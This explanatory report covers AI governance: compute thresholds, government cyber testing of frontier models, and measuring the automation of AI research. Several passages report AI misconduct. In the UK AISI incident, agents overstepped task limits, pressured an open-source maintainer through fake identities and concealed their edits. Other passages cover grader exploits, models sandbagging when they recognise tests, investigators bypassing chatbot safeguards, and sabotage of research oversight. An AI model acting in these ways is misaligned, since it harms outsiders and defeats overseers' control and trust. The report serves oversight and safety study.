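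A rising threshold is more likely to catch the first AGI than later ones. The first developer to reach AGI will probably use a lot of compute, since the companies closest to it also have the most chips. If the first system took 10^27 FLOP, developers limited to 10^25 could match it about four years later if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, or just over a year later if it fell by a factor of 60. If AGI then sped up AI research, the compute needed could fall faster, which would shorten the gap.

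### Which losses governments could reverse

*The Closing Window* is by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that favours restraint. It assumes a plan in which governments would ban training above a compute threshold, move sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. It then describes 15 ways this plan could become harder or impossible to carry out.

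| Barnett's rating | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international inspection; states fail to deter violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts |
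| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or heavier use of inference weaken training limits; someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can survive on its own |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he doesn't say how likely each event is. Their pattern is sensible, because governments can change a policy or replace a broken monitoring device but cannot make researchers forget a better algorithm or be sure of recovering every copy of a file. The label "reversible" can be too generous, though, since a state that refuses inspections may never change its mind.

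MIRI's position affects the plan more than it affects the analysis of tracking. Barnett wants very high assurance because he thinks a single model could cause disaster. He argues that a government that wants to slow or steer AI would need largely the same infrastructure as one that wants to halt it. But he concedes that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments that rely on legal liability or company reports. A ministry that only wants early notice of AGI could therefore tolerate some of the gaps he worries about.

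### Hidden chips and scattered training

Tracking new chips at the factory is easier than finding chips already sold. Smuggled chips may be missing from the records investigators would normally follow, and governments may keep others in military data centres they don't want anyone to inspect. Some governments might stockpile chips if they expected a ban.

Even if governments can locate nearly all AI chips, the rest can still be dangerous. If the world had ten million chips as powerful as an H100 and governments could locate 99 percent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 23 days. If the missing chips all had to be in one building, their power use would make the run hard to hide.

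Distributed training could remove that obstacle. The chips in a training run normally exchange updates constantly over very fast connections, so developers put them close together. Newer methods let separate sites work for longer between exchanges. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through graded attempts at tasks, needs fewer exchanges and so suits distributed training particularly well.

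Splitting a training run across sites wouldn't exempt it from the EU's threshold, which applies to a model's total compute wherever the chips are, but it would make a dishonest developer harder to catch. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers. Each would bring more ordinary users under surveillance, and a competent developer might still disguise its traffic.

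To keep the problem small, he would require new chips to contain tamper-resistant devices that report the chips' location, and would encourage small buyers to rent computing power from the cloud. Renting would leave the chips in large, visible data centres. It would also make AI developers more dependent on a few cloud companies, a drawback he doesn't weigh.

### Why inference is harder to watch

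Running a finished model, known as inference, is much harder to monitor than training one. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single copy can run on only a few. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't reassure other countries, because training produces many copies and nobody can yet prove that all of them are gone.

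A training run looks much the same whatever the model will eventually be used for, but an inspector monitoring inference has to distinguish a chemist designing a medicine from one designing a poison, possibly with the same model. That requires reading what people ask the model, which raises privacy problems that counting chips does not.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. But none of the 20 was adequate against a state-level organisation running its own model. Someone who retrains a model can also remove controls built into it. Ansari assigned the ratings himself, and a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five, so the individual ratings are less certain than the overall findings.

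Cloud companies could do some of the monitoring by checking who their customers are. These checks are easier for training, where a few large customers book long jobs, than for inference, where software sends many small requests. A company running its own model in its own data centre has no outside cloud provider to check it.

AI research agents make this weakness especially important for AGI. Suppose a developer has notified the Commission of a model and finished training it on 100,000 chips. If each copy needs eight chips, the same cluster could then run 12,500 copies, which might write code and design experiments around the clock. The developer could make rapid progress without starting another large training run, and its notification would not change.

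The EU guidelines exempt compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into better training methods. It is unclear whether the exemption would apply if an AI agent ran the experiment, drew the lesson and changed the training code.

The Act may also not cover a model that never leaves the company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. A developer could argue that a research-only model meets neither condition. But Ansari cites legal research that finds only narrow exceptions for internal use, so a court may have to settle the question.

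Agents still need hardware. A few copies could run almost anywhere, but thousands would probably need a large cluster, which governments could already have on a register. Governments could use the register to estimate the capacity for automated research, but not to tell whether any was taking place. A breakdown of compute by use would help, but the developer would have to supply it.

### The case against compute rules

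Many critics think compute is the wrong thing to regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can change what the model will do, yet it typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original.

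Inference further weakens the relationship between training compute and capability, because a model may answer better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. As an illustration, Ansari describes a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can use more compute when answering. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This sum would be a better guide to capability, but a regulator could not calculate it reliably before release, because users decide later how long to run the model.

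Supporters of compute limits disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which only four specify thresholds. The level at which those four would ban training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Whoever sets a limit will have to use judgement, because the scientific evidence doesn't yet single out one number.

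These objections are more damaging to a ban than to a reporting duty, because a company whose harmless model is banned loses a product, while one that has to report it only fills in a form and perhaps answers questions. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but likes it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They can also estimate it before training, when nobody can test the model. Ansari therefore reasonably keeps thresholds as a first filter, and wants other controls after training.

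A compute threshold will miss models trained with little compute, so a government also needs to test some models below it, especially small ones that perform unusually well.

### What compute data would reveal about AGI

With good compute records, a government would know which companies could attempt a training run much larger than any before, and roughly when they could begin. A sudden order for chips or a new power connection might give it a year or more of notice, since data centres take time to build. That is long enough to recruit evaluators and negotiate access to the model. The government could also see foreign sites, but it would be less certain who was using them and for what.

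The records would not show whether the resulting model was AGI. The largest training run in history could produce a disappointing model, while an existing model could become AGI after its developer gave it better tools and more computing time to work through problems. The records also would not show what researchers had discovered about training, which could matter more than another hundred thousand chips.

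Tracking chips and data centres would mostly still work for AGI because large-scale training and large-scale automated research both need hardware. Training thresholds would work less well, and would need frequent revision even if developers always reported honestly. The EU's reporting duty applies to models, while the American proposal that would also have covered clusters is no longer under consideration. A government starting afresh would do better to register large clusters first, then require their operators to report major changes in how they use them.

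## Government testing of frontier models

A government can use compute records to anticipate a large model, but someone has to run the model to learn what it can do. Britain and the United States do much of this testing before a developer releases a model. They have focused on abilities with obvious security implications, above all cyberattack.

### From agreement to release

Testing in both countries is voluntary, so it starts with an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI earlier agreed to give NIST access to "major new models" before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

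The developer then supplies a version of the model, and the testing can be brief. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Testers next decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Tests with the safeguards off show what the model could do for someone who stole it or bypassed its filters, while tests with them on show what an ordinary customer could get from it. A government can run the second kind without the developer's permission. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly ran one such test on each of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, all four at some point refused requests,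 removed information or suspended the account. The investigators still bypassed the safeguards and got an attack plan from each model in under 12 hours, and outside experts judged the plans viable. The tests show that the safeguards could fail, but four tests are too few to rank the companies.

Task design takes the most work. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the simplest kind of cyber test, the model must break into a single system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, where the model must chain dozens of steps. Agencies often bring in outside specialists to build such tests. UK AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps on its hardest range. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in partnership with CAISSI.

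A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers run each task several times. They also set a token budget, because a model that can work for longer usually gets further. The software around the model (its scaffold) lets it issue commands and see the results, and better scaffolds produce better scores.

Finally, the testers report to officials and the developer, and sometimes to the public. The American centre has recently stopped publishing its findings, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. UK AISI published its GPT-6.2 Astra results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

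Neither country has a rule that makes a model's release depend on test results. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability on its own scale, and Constantin reports that the British test results supported that rating. The most visible consequence was that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations at risk of attack to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

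### What UK AISI found

One of UK AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from first exploration to complete takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

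The simulated company had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

UK AISI meant Zero Energy, the range it unveiled in December, to be much harder. It follows many good security practices and contains no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts with a computer that can reach the network, but without login details, and must obtain the credentials of the main administrator in the company's research division.

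| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
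| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The institute also observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have improved them.

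Other features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. Automated software protected the machines, but no security team was watching. The testers had turned off one Windows defence that did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so Zero Energy did not test a complete attack from outside. The NCSC said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

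UK AISI also uses a set of shorter cyber tasks to estimate how quickly time horizons are growing. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

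Leaving out any single model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is less certain for long tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the institute timed human experts on just over a third of all tasks, relying on expert estimates for the rest.

### One model, two results

The two Mythos Preview results came from different checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The change on The Last Ones, from 3 successes to 6, could be luck. If the checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least that large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons (p = 0.37 on Fisher's exact test). Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, is better evidence of a real improvement, because only the later checkpoint completed it. UK AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release.

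A single test before release measures one checkpoint with one token budget and one scaffold. If the developer trains the model further, the result may be out of date by launch. Even if it doesn't, a larger budget might raise the score, since Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

How often a government should retest depends on how fast the ability is growing. If the ability doubles every d months and the agency tests every r months, it can grow between tests by a factor of

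2^(r/d)

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a time horizon would grow 5.9-fold between yearly tests, but only about 1.6-fold between quarterly ones. A longer horizon doesn't directly mean more harm, so the formula is a starting point for a schedule, and officials still have to choose an acceptable gap.

Repeating an existing test is cheap by government standards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 in model usage, so another 12 runs would cost roughly $2,000, plus staff time. Getting the next checkpoint is harder, especially if the developer doesn't plan to sell it. An agreement that covers only "major new models" leaves room to argue about whether a retrained version of an old model counts.

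### Why the tests run out

METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software work. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and k determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. If the model completes most of even the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50 percent beyond the data, and h is an extrapolation.

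In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's announcement in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI progress, replied that the ceiling exists only because METR accepts so much failure. According to a reading of the same results in thezvi's post, Mythos Preview's horizon is below four hours at 80 percent reliability and below five minutes at 99 percent. With h at 16 hours and k at 1, the formula produces a similar pattern, giving a horizon of four hours at 80 percent and about ten minutes at 99 percent.

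Marcus is right that a hospital or tax office should consider the stricter figure before leaving a system unsupervised. The looser figure is more relevant to a government worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker can often try again. thezvi also argues that models get stuck on a few short tasks and that this lowers the high-reliability figures, which would make those figures a poor guide to most other work.

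Cheating also complicates the estimate. Suppose a model completes eight of ten long tasks, but in three of them exploits a flaw in the grading program. Its success rate is 80 percent if the testers count those three as successes, 50 percent if they count them as failures, and 71 percent if they discard them. When only a few long tasks determine the horizon, that choice can change the estimate greatly. METR's 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

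UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its own task set because, without the limit, recent models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. The limit makes old and new models easier to compare, but it probably also hides some of the recent models' progress, since they gain the most from larger budgets. Even with the limit, the later Mythos Preview checkpoint completed all six of the longest tasks every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than eight months earlier, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the set's longest task, would have taken just over two years.

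Frontier models have quickly caught up with harder tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a test range that took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used it. In July, British and American testers used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, to assess Kimi K3, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By September, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on the same test.

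A test that every new model passes can still show how efficiently they pass it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect records on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours. Cost matters for security because it affects how many targets an attacker could afford to attack, but it does not show whether the model could succeed against a harder target.

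Testing for AGI would require much longer tasks. If an agency wanted 50 tasks that each take a skilled person a month (about 160 hours), and had three people complete each one to measure how long it takes, it would need 24,000 hours of expert work, or about 13 person-years. The agency could spread the work across many people, but it would still need at least a month, and models might improve considerably while it was building the tasks. It could save money by estimating how long the tasks take instead, but the measure would be less trustworthy.

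### Tests that the model may recognise

Models may sometimes recognise that they are being tested, for example because a simulated company with no real employees or customers looks artificial. A model that noticed might behave more cautiously than it would with a customer, or deliberately do badly, and either would make the result too reassuring. The result could also be too alarming if a model mistook real people for part of an exercise.

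UK AISI can't rule out the last possibility in an incident it discovered on 28 July 2026. Its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

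UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs. Those nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

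In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

Faulty instructions explain part of this behaviour. In some runs the prompt misled the agent into believing that it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the task. But other agents misbehaved with the correct instructions. The institute hadn't told any of them to stay away from real people, because it hadn't thought this necessary. It found mixed evidence on whether the agents knew their actions were real. This makes it hard to predict how the same models would behave elsewhere, but the open-source maintainer faced the same risk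 whatever the agent believed.

The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Staff found it through general security monitoring because nobody was watching the runs in real time. UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. When a government depends on one testing body, a pause like this also leaves a gap in the government's monitoring.

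American agencies have drawn a similar lesson. In October, NIST and two security agencies advised organisations that train or evaluate agents to expect them to find configuration mistakes frequently. They also recommended disposable computers and short lists of permitted connections, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This soon happened in Zero Energy, where the models exploited the router mistake that its builders had missed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI ran the test with the internet off, so the exploit did not endanger outsiders.

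Isolating an agent from the internet makes a test safer but less informative. Testers can't see what the agent would do with access, so they may underestimate an attacker's options or miss a tendency to misbehave. They can simulate parts of the internet, but a model may recognise a simulation more easily than the real thing.

### Executive Order 14409

The American order of June 2026 gives security agencies the lead role in testing. Section 3 of the Federal Register text requires them to develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

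In a process that is voluntary at every step, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners.

NIST, the parent of the centre that had done most of the public testing, has only a supporting role. The order requires the lead agencies to consult NIST on the programme's design, but doesn't list it among those the NSA director consults about individual models.

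*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the White House had completed the framework. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Without that list, outsiders can't tell what share of frontier models the programme covers. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order provides no new money, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract thieves.

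The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. With no outside experts to check the work, an error could go unnoticed. The federation also complains that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, even though that choice determines who can start strengthening their defences first.

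The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But many of them work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of industry. They could still catch technical mistakes, which are the federation's main concern. Secrecy also prevents developers from training a model on the test questions.

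The programme measures only cyber capabilities, so better checks would not make it a test for AGI. A model that could run a company or a research laboratory might never qualify as "covered" if it were mediocre at hacking. The 30 days also count back from a planned release to partners, so a participating developer that planned to keep a model for its own staff would have no deadline for offering access.

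The original proposal gave the government 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House had postponed an earlier signing over worries about American competitiveness. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, since UK AISI finished its runs on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. Neither 30 nor 90 days is long enough to build a new test like Zero Energy after a model proves too capable for the old ones.

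### Testing an AGI-level model

Secure facilities and experienced staff would be at least as useful for testing AGI as they are for testing current models. UK AISI went from The Last Ones to Zero Energy within eight months because it already had people who could build a range and partners who could review it. Its methods would also apply to AGI, including repeated runs, fixed budgets and careful records of what each test leaves out. Some facilities might need to be rebuilt to contain more capable agents.

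Fixed sets of tasks would not work as a test for AGI. Even in cyber security, where success is easy to define and a computer can check it, models quickly solve all the tasks. AGI must also be good at work such as negotiating, planning and giving legal advice, where experts often disagree about the best answer. A government would also have to test how well the model does AI research.

A single test before release would work worst if AI research sped up. If time horizons doubled every month, a government would have to retest about every 18 days to keep growth between tests below 50 percent. UK AISI published its GPT-6.2 Astra results 18 days after the last test run. Officials can receive results before the public does, but testing that often would still require permanent access to the developer's newest checkpoints, whether or not the developer planned to release them.

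A government could replace some fixed tests with samples of current work. Evaluators might give a model recent audit files or software faults from a government department, ask experienced staff to do the same work separately, and have specialists compare the results without knowing which came from the model. The department would keep producing new tasks, and the model would be less likely to identify the work as a test. Reviewing the answers would be slow and expensive. The files would also contain real people's information, so evaluators would need tighter containment than for tests that use an invented company.

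## Measuring how far AI automates AI research

A model's score on a research task shows what it could contribute to its developer's work. Governments also need to know how much it already contributes, because AI that speeds up AI research would make every other capability arrive sooner. Suppose a law takes eighteen months to pass. A developer that takes a year to produce each generation of models would produce one new generation in that time, but it would produce six if automation cut its cycle to three months.

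Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The companies currently decide what to disclose. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these voluntary disclosures "patchy" and warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

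### Would the process sustain itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think it might not. Good ideas may get harder to find, or research may run short of something that AI can't supply. They work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. In simplified notation, the condition is

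r × e × c > 1

The return to research, r, is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. The second term, e, is the proportional rise in research effort when a model scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third, c, is how many points a model gains from better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5, so a 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. If each point raised research effort by 15 percent, 0.065 points would raise it by about 1 percent, enough to improve algorithms by another 1 percent. If each point raised research effort by more than 15 percent, each improvement would lead to a larger one, and progress would accelerate.

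The best available estimate of e is lower, at about 9 percent a point. Anthropic staff reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. The estimate is the gain per point that, compounded over 16 points, gives a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely exaggerated, which would make the true figure even lower.

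Both the 9 percent figure and the 15 percent threshold are uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as an estimate cited in the same paper suggests, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the condition is met. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which each new point probably became more useful than the last. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that no self-sustaining loop exists, and much of the data that would improve it is in company accounts.

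Shortages could still break the loop, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. By one estimate in the paper, OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. A developer with ten times as many ideas but the same number of chips would mostly have more experiments waiting to run. Some algorithms also deliver their full benefit only in larger training runs, so even an excellent automated researcher might have to wait for a new data centre.

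Progress could also come in spurts. If a training process has two equally expensive steps and AI makes the first almost free, the total cost falls by nearly half and efficiency nearly doubles. Further work on that step then saves almost nothing, and progress slows until AI can improve the second. Models might also improve rapidly at work a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but slowly at management or legal advice. A developer's research might then accelerate while its best model remained well short of AGI.

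Forecasts reflect this uncertainty. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Jack Clark of Anthropic has since given a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. His forecast isn't directly comparable with those in the study because it concerns a capability rather than the speed of progress.

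Governments have reason to track research automation whether or not the speedup it causes would last. If the pace of research doubled for only two years, those two years would still produce four years of progress at the previous rate.

### How automation affects progress and oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for tracking how far AI automates AI research. It divides the research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A model that suggests hypotheses automates a little of this work, and a team of artificial researchers might automate all of it.

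Automation could speed up AI progress, but some kinds of research may speed up more than others. Safety research may lag because its results are harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. Courts, legislatures and retraining programmes may not speed up at all. The order in which capabilities arrive also matters because, for example, defenders gain if AI becomes good at predicting biological attacks before it becomes good at helping someone carry one out.

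Automation also changes how well people control the research. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to steer it, for example by reviewing code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets.

Suppose 1,000 code changes a week at a company need careful human review and staff review 900 of them, leaving a gap of 100. The company then brings in AI agents, which raise the number needing review to 5,000, and AI review tools, which let staff check 1,800. Staff now do twice as much oversight as before, but the gap has grown to 3,200.

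AI could instead narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept. They might also make fewer mistakes than people, so less of their work would need checking. Researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on review, but they could just as easily spend it building more capable models. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight a company achieves. A company with excellent monitoring tools may decide that they take too much time to use.

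### Fourteen things to measure

No single metric measures all of this, so Chan and colleagues propose fourteen, in four groups. The feasibility ratings in the table are theirs.

| Group | Metric | What it would show | Feasibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks | Whether models could do the work | High | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
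| Experiments | Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Moderate | Costly, and human skill varies between trials |
| Experiments | Staged sabotage | How often a company catches a model told to misbehave | Low to moderate | Says nothing about unprompted misbehaviour |
| Experiments | Misalignment tests | Tendencies to deceive, cheat or sabotage | High | Models may recognise the test |
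| Experiments | Compute efficiency | How much less compute a given score needs each year | Moderate to high | The cause of a gain is unclear |
| Surveys | Staff views on productivity | Speed-ups by task and by team | High | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Surveys | AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | Staff may understate it |
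| Operations | Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Moderate | Hours don't measure effort or quality |
| Operations | Defects in AI-generated work | How many errors get past review | Low to moderate | Some defects are hard to define or find |
| Operations | Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research | Low to moderate | Models may evade detection |
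| Organisation | Headcount and performance | Whether fewer people do the research | Moderate to high | Hiring may rise until automation is nearly complete |
| Organisation | Distribution of compute | How much compute internal agents use | Moderate to high | Companies classify work differently |
| Organisation | Capital share of spending | Whether spending moves from staff to compute | High | Larger training runs have the same effect |
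| Organisation | AI permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rule |

The easiest metrics mostly use information that companies already have from running capability and misalignment tests, surveying staff and tracking spending on chips. The metrics that most directly measure the oversight gap need new systems. To count defects in AI-written code, for instance, a company would have to label that code, sample it, record who reviewed it, and track it long enough for errors to appear.

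In a staged sabotage test, testers copy the company's research systems into a closed environment and instruct a model to insert a hidden flaw or falsify an experiment. They then measure the percentage of attempts that the company's safeguards catch. A low percentage is clear evidence that the safeguards are inadequate, but a high one is less conclusive, because a model that misbehaved on its own initiative might choose methods the testers hadn't thought of.

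Several metrics are more useful when a company reports them by team. If AI doubles the speed of the group that trains new models but barely helps the safety group, a company-wide average would not show the difference. Some metrics are also easier to interpret together. A rise in AI's influence over important decisions would be more worrying if AI-generated work also contained more defects.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag, because they measure automation that has already happened. Companies also collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. The metrics may also rise only slightly when research speeds up the most. If AI did 95 percent of the research but people still chose its direction, that one human task could hold back the whole process. Automating it would add only five percentage points to the total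 but might greatly increase the pace.

### What governments could collect in confidence

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, and name four promising candidates: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute, and the capital share of spending. These are sensible choices because companies have little reason to publish this information, unlike good benchmark scores, which attract customers and recruits. A list of sabotage attempts would alarm them, and a breakdown of compute would help competitors.

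To track AI's role in high-stakes decisions, a company could add a few questions to the form it already uses to approve a large training run. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options, analysed the evidence or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also record how they checked its work. These reports would show a government where AI influenced decisions, but not whether the decisions were good.

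A subversion report would describe what the model tried to do, which task it was working on, how the company noticed, and how much damage the attempt did or could have done. The company would also judge whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The number of reported attempts could rise because models were behaving worse or because the company had installed a better monitor, and a company that didn't look for subversion would report zero attempts.

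Capital share is compute spending as a percentage of all research and development spending:

capital share = compute costs / total R&D spending × 100

Suppose a developer's only spending is $8 million on compute and $2 million on staff. Its capital share is 80 percent. A year later it spends $18 million on compute and still $2 million on staff, so the share rises to 90 percent. The developer may have bought the extra compute to run AI researchers or just to do a larger training run.

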